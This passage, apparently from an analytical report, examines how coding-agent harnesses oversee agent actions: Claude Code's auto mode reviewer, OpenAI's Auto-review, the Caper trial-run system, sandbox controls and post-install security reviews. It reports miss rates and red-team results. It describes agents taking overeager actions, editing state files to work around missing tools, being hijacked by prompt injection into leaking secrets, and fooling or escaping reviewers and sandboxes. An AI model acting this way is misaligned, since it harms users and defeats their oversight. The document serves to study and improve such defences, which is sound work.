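It is more reasonable to expect a prompt to be accurate about information the software already has or can easily check than to expect full disclosure. The prompt for `npm run build` can't list everything a chain of scripts might do, and a vendor that tried would produce prompts nobody reads. The information a prompt should get right includes the real destination of a write and the names of the servers a project would start. Gemini CLI already listed the server names. Warnings about writes outside the project should also be fairly rare, so users are less likely to ignore them than most other warnings.

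Wiz notes that Google, AWS and Cursor all chose to treat its finding as a vulnerability. Their response shows that a fix was practical, as does Anthropic's own warning, whatever prompted it. It doesn't settle the dispute, since a vendor might fix something because the fix is easy and the publicity is bad.

Anthropic's rulings are also in tension with its later product decisions. In 2025, it told Checkmarx that users must review every prompt in full. In August 2026, it argued that many users approve prompts reflexively, and made auto mode the default. The first position is about what users are responsible for and the second is about what they will do, so the two don't strictly contradict each other, but Anthropic now has evidence that most users won't do the review its threat model requires.

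The classification also has practical effects. Cursor and AWS each published a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Security teams use these entries to find and update affected versions. A vendor that rejects a report can still improve the product: Anthropic added a warning, and Microsoft said it would explore improvements. But without an advisory, a company running an old version may never learn that the prompts shown to its developers could name the wrong file.

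## Automated review and containment as substitutes for vigilance

If most users won't review every prompt in full, the company that makes a coding agent can ask less of them. It can have an automated reviewer judge the agent's actions, or use a sandbox to limit the damage from harmful actions that nobody caught. Tests now give some idea of how well each approach works.

### How auto mode decides

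Although auto mode is the default for interactive sessions, scripted runs of Claude Code still start in Manual mode, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). In auto mode, as Anthropic describes it, an action goes through these steps:

1. A probe scans web pages, files and command output before the agent sees them. If some text looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, the probe adds a warning.
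2. The agent proposes an action. Claude Code allows read-only actions, actions that match a narrow allow rule, and file edits inside the project. It sends everything else to a reviewing model.
3. The reviewing model gives a quick yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block if in doubt.
4. If the quick answer is to block, the model considers the same material again and reasons about it before deciding.
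5. If the model still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without working around the block.
6. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In a scripted run there is nobody to ask, so it stops.

Suppose the agent fixing the broken build reads a library's notes that tell it to upload the project's secrets. If the probe doesn't flag the notes, the agent may propose the upload. Anthropic shows the reviewing model only the user's messages and the agent's actions, so it doesn't see the notes. It can still reject the upload, because a request to fix a build doesn't justify sending secrets to an unknown server.

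Anthropic also hides the agent's explanations from the reviewer so that the agent can't talk it into approving something. But this means the reviewer can't check where the agent got its facts. If the agent cancels job "abc123", the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up that name or made it up.

Anthropic has since added hard denials for actions such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination. Auto mode is supposed to block these actions even if the user asks for them. To go ahead, the user must run the command themselves or leave auto mode. Leaving auto mode also reactivates the user's broad allow rules, so someone who switches modes for one upload may lose protection against other commands.

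The reviewer now also gets some facts that aren't in the command's text. Before a `git reset --hard`, for example, its input includes whether the project has uncommitted work.

### Miss rates of 17% and 81%

Anthropic's first published results, from March 2026, cover three sets of actions:

| Set of actions | Size | Error | Quick check only | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions from employees' sessions | 10,000 | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
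| Real overeager actions | 52 | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second check removes most of the false alarms but also lets through more of the dangerous actions. For an agent that takes 200 harmless actions a day, the quick check alone would wrongly block 17 of them, while both checks together would block fewer than one. Anthropic evidently decided that fewer false alarms were worth a higher miss rate. That is defensible, because a reviewer that constantly interrupts work may lead people to switch to bypass mode, which has no reviewer.

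The 17% figure is also imprecise because it is based on only 52 actions. The true rate for actions of this kind could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

An independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), produced a much worse result. The researchers wrote 128 requests for DevOps work (deploying and running software) in which the user's goal was clear but the target, extent or risk was not. They examined 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81.0% of the dangerous ones (95% confidence interval: 73.8% to 87.4%).

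Part of the reason is that 36.8% of the actions were file edits inside the project, which auto mode allows without review. When the command-line tool for a job was missing, agents often edited the system's state files instead, with much the same effect. In clean-up tasks, where this was most common, the miss rate reached 92.9%.

But the reviewing model also did badly on the 160 actions it did see. It blocked 29.7% of the dangerous ones and 31.9% of the harmless ones, so on these requests a block was almost no evidence of whether an action was dangerous. The two `make clean` commands posed a similar problem, except that the missing information there was in the Makefile, while here the user had never written it down.

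The two miss rates are compatible, as Ji and colleagues say. Anthropic's 17% covers overeager actions that someone at the company had noticed during real work. The 81% covers requests designed to be ambiguous and includes actions that auto mode never sends for review. Neither figure is the chance that a session ends in harm, which also depends on how often the agent tries something dangerous.

If a fifth of a company's dangerous actions came from requests as vague as these, and the rest resembled Anthropic's set, the overall miss rate would be 0.8 × 17% + 0.2 × 81%, or about 30%. The one-fifth share is hypothetical, and Anthropic has changed auto mode since the April test, but the calculation shows that an automated reviewer's miss rate depends on how people write their requests. A threat model that relies on auto mode still assumes that users will state the limits of the task.

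### Deliberate attacks on the reviewer

Apollo Research, a British AI safety startup, tested auto mode for Anthropic by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic strengthened the reviewer against the attacks that had succeeded, mainly by giving it more context. Apollo then tried a second set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

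Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The result on the unseen attacks is better evidence of a general improvement, because the combined figure includes attacks Anthropic had studied. Anthropic cautions that 7% isn't the miss rate in ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

Anthropic also commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test indirect prompt injection. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

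| Agent and model | With an automated reviewer | With approval checks off |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, recent Claude models | 0% | 0.09% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% | 19.03% |

Almost every attack on the Claude models failed even without auto mode, so the zero result with it mainly shows that the models themselves resisted these attacks. The Codex figures are better evidence of what a reviewer can add, since OpenAI's Auto-review cut the success rate by about 69%. OpenAI had already released a newer version of Auto-review when Anthropic published the comparison, so the current rate may differ.

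Willison, who wants more independent testing, suggested trying an attack through instructions in a malicious third-party package.

### How Auto-review differs

OpenAI's Auto-review has a narrower scope than auto mode. According to the May 2026 documentation, it reviews only requests to cross the sandbox boundary, such as by opening a blocked network connection or editing files outside the permitted folders. OpenAI says Auto-review can approve low-risk actions, and also high-risk ones if the user has given enough authorisation.

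OpenAI's reviewer receives the output of earlier commands and can run read-only checks, so it has information that Anthropic's reviewer lacks. But that output may contain an attacker's text, which Anthropic's design keeps away from its reviewer.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Codex carried out 9,280 of them in the sandbox. With manual approval, users would have had to answer requests for the other 720. Auto-review approved 713 of these and denied seven. After the denials, the agent found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

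In OpenAI's own tests on synthetic cases, Auto-review missed 9.7% of overeager actions and 0.7% of prompt injections. The prompt injection figure covers only attacks that run external code or exfiltrate data. Including attacks that delete or tamper with data raises the miss rate to 9.8%, although Trębacz and colleagues considered most of the additional misses too minor to block. They also report that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands, and they don't expect such systems to provide guarantees.

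If Auto-review denies three requests in a row, or ten of the last 50 in one turn, Codex interrupts the turn. A user who disagrees with a denial can approve that exact action for one retry, but the reviewer only takes the approval into account and can refuse again. This is safer than a "don't ask again" button because a user can't approve a whole class of commands with one careless answer.

### Judging a command by its effects

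Caper, the system in *Shall We Approve?*, can tell the two `make clean` cases apart because it runs each command in a container before judging it.

Caper takes a snapshot of the container, then runs the command with the network off and records what it does. It holds back the command's output and reduces the recording to a short report of changed files, attempted connections and any secrets read. A language model compares this report with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result, so the command runs only once. If not, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

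The paper tests Caper on two sets of tasks. SABER has 682 development requests that can lead to harm if the agent isn't careful. YoloFS-Ext has 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command runs a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites files. Each YoloFS-Ext task also has a safe version, with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

| Reviewer | Harm on SABER | Harm on YoloFS-Ext | Safe twins blocked |
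|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | n/a |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |

Four other reviewers that judged only text were no better than auto mode at preventing harm on either set. The closest rival on YoloFS-Ext, with 35.3% harm, showed the agent its file changes afterwards and relied on the agent to undo them. On SABER, that system allowed slightly more harm than having no reviewer, partly because undoing file changes cannot reverse a password leak.

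In one task, the user asked the agent to migrate a database with `make migrate`. Auto mode allowed the command, which also deleted three tables. Caper's report showed the database shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB, and the model blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration script.

Observing the effects helped most with harmless commands. Without the report, the same model allowed harm in 17.6% of the dangerous YoloFS-Ext tasks but blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. When it predicted the effects from the project's files, it allowed harm in 3.9% of the dangerous tasks but still blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. A developer would soon turn off a reviewer that blocked most of their ordinary commands.

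These results come from Caper's own developers, who also built YoloFS-Ext. They ran auto mode with models from other companies, so its scores may not match those of the product Anthropic ships. No attacker in the tests tried to fool Caper, for instance with a program that behaves well until the trial run is over. Caper also can't undo anything that happens outside the container, such as a change to a remote database. But it is fast enough for ordinary use, typically taking about three seconds to make a decision.

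### Limits that survive a wrong "yes"

Because a sandbox limits what every command can reach, the harness can let more commands run without asking. Anthropic found that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use. For the hypothetical developer who sees 200 prompts a day, that would leave 32.

Anthropic argues that a sandbox has to limit both file and network access. If the network is open, a hijacked agent can upload the user's SSH keys. If the agent can write to any file, it may be able to change one that lets it escape the sandbox and reach the network.

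NVIDIA's security team makes three controls mandatory:

| Control | Example of what it prevents |
|---|---|
| Network connections only to known destinations | Sending secrets to an attacker's server |
| No writing outside the project folder | Changing `~/.zshrc`, which runs automatically when a terminal opens |
| No writing to the agent's configuration files, wherever they are | Adding an MCP server that runs outside the sandbox |

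The first control still lets a person approve a new destination, but the others leave less room for approvals given out of fatigue. NVIDIA wants company policy to block writes to known sensitive files even if the user approves them. It doesn't want the tool to offer approval for changes to agent configuration at all, so users would have to edit those files by hand. When users can approve an exception to an isolation rule, NVIDIA wants a fresh decision each time and rejects "allow once, run many".

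A limit on writing outside the project could also have stopped the GhostApproval edit, whichever file the prompt named, but only if it covered the agent's file tools. Anthropic notes that Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts only shell commands, while file tools, MCP servers and hooks (commands that run automatically at set points) still run directly on the user's machine. To restrict those too, the user has to run all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine.

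Even a complete sandbox doesn't prevent harm from actions it permits. The dangerous `make clean` deletes files inside the project, where the agent must be able to write. Any permitted network route can also carry data out. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic favours fixed limits over relying only on prompts or the model's own safeguards, but had to revise its designs after failures involving permitted network routes. A threat model should therefore list what its sandbox allows as well as what it blocks.

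### A security review after installation

An agent may also catch its own mistake if asked to look again. In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) tested attacks that change only a project's setup documents, for example so that they point to an untrusted package server. They asked agents to set up the project and didn't mention security.

In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 installed the malicious package in all ten runs. When the user then casually asked for a quick security review of what the agent had installed, the same model identified the package every time and recommended removing it.

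Bagmar and Saraf conclude that the model had enough knowledge to spot the danger, but that the setup task hadn't led it to use that knowledge. Users need no expertise to ask the follow-up question, but they have to remember to ask it. A harness can trigger the review more reliably, so Bagmar and Saraf recommend running it automatically after every installation.

This seems sensible, but the review came after the package's code had run, so it can prompt a user to replace exposed passwords but can't prevent the exposure. The evidence also covers only one attack and effectively one model, because Claude Opus 4.8 refused to install the package.

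Bagmar and Saraf also built a program that checks a package's name, source and version before `pip install` runs. It caught the attack in 10 of the 11 scenarios it was built for. It missed the one in which an error message recommended a real but unrelated package. Even without the program, every agent they tested had refused to install that package. The program doesn't cover some other ways of installing packages, so an attacker could try those instead.

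The study had no human comparison group, so it can't show whether a developer who typed the install command by hand would have noticed the strange server.

### Whether automation makes people less careful

If a program checks most actions, people may pay less attention to the decisions that remain. The average user may already pay little attention to approval prompts, since testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. But someone who misses only 5% of overeager actions when checking by hand would be worse off relying on an automated reviewer that misses 17%.

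Finished code is a bigger concern, because auto mode lets the agent edit project files on the assumption that people can review the changes later. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) describes a study of 25,264 pull requests (proposed code changes) that agents opened between May and July 2025. In 78.9% of them, a single developer handled the whole review, including any fixes. The study doesn't measure how carefully these developers read the code. But if a lone reviewer is less careful because the automated checks passed, often nobody else will look at the code.

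In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants missed most of the errors that automatic checks hadn't detected, and usually felt confident when they did. This fits the objection that checks make people careless, but the experiment can't show that they do, because every task came with checks.

Anthropic's Claude Code team offers some evidence on the other side. According to @IT's *まだPRで疲弊してるの？*, which summarises an October 2026 post by Anthropic, a classifier sorts the team's code changes by risk. Low-risk changes need no human approval if they pass the automated reviews, medium-risk changes need one person and high-risk changes need two. Between June and September, the number of merged changes more than doubled, while the share the team had to reverse fell by over 40%.

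This suggests that a team can cut back on human review without an obvious rise in failures, but the evidence comes from a company's report on its own product, and the team also relied on several other automated checks. Teams reverse a change only after someone notices a problem, so if people were paying less attention, a subtle security flaw could stay in the code without affecting the figures.

### The decisions that remain

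An automated reviewer can check an agent's action against the limits in the user's request. At Anthropic, someone asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control. Auto mode blocked the attempt. A request like "Clean up old branches" contains no such limit, so the user has to supply one. NVIDIA's guidance also leaves users responsible for wrong or manipulated output, and Anthropic still advises them to review high-stakes production changes themselves.

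Some of these decisions are easier for users when the agent asks what they intend than when it asks them to approve an action. Most developers can immediately answer "Only the branches on your machine, or the shared ones too?", but they might not notice the difference in a long deletion command.

When the agent does need approval, the prompt could follow four principles. The table applies them to the branch clean-up, with invented details.

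| Principle | In the branch clean-up |
|---|---|
| Few prompts | The agent lists and compares branches without asking |
| True targets | "Delete these 14 branches from the shared server", with their names |
| Stated consequences | "Three contain work that isn't saved anywhere else" |
| A safe default | The branches stay unless the user chooses to delete them |

OpenAI recommends keeping prompts rare by adjusting the sandbox to cover common safe work, instead of repeatedly sending the same routine requests to a reviewer. Making prompts rare probably isn't enough. In Yan's experiment, where the prompts didn't explain the reviewer's concern, filtering out harmless requests didn't make people stricter. The warnings that worked in the phishing trial were both rare and specific to dangerous emails.

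A harness can often find a command's true target by following file links and filling in variables before it asks the user for approval. For local commands, a trial run like Caper's could show the consequences. A harness can't safely try out a change to a live database, so it should tell the user that the full effect is unknown and whether a tested backup exists.

A safe default will work better if the agent can work on other parts of the task while it waits, because the user will then feel less pressure to approve something unread. None of the experiments on approving agent actions combined all four principles, so it is still unclear how much using them together would raise the catch rate.
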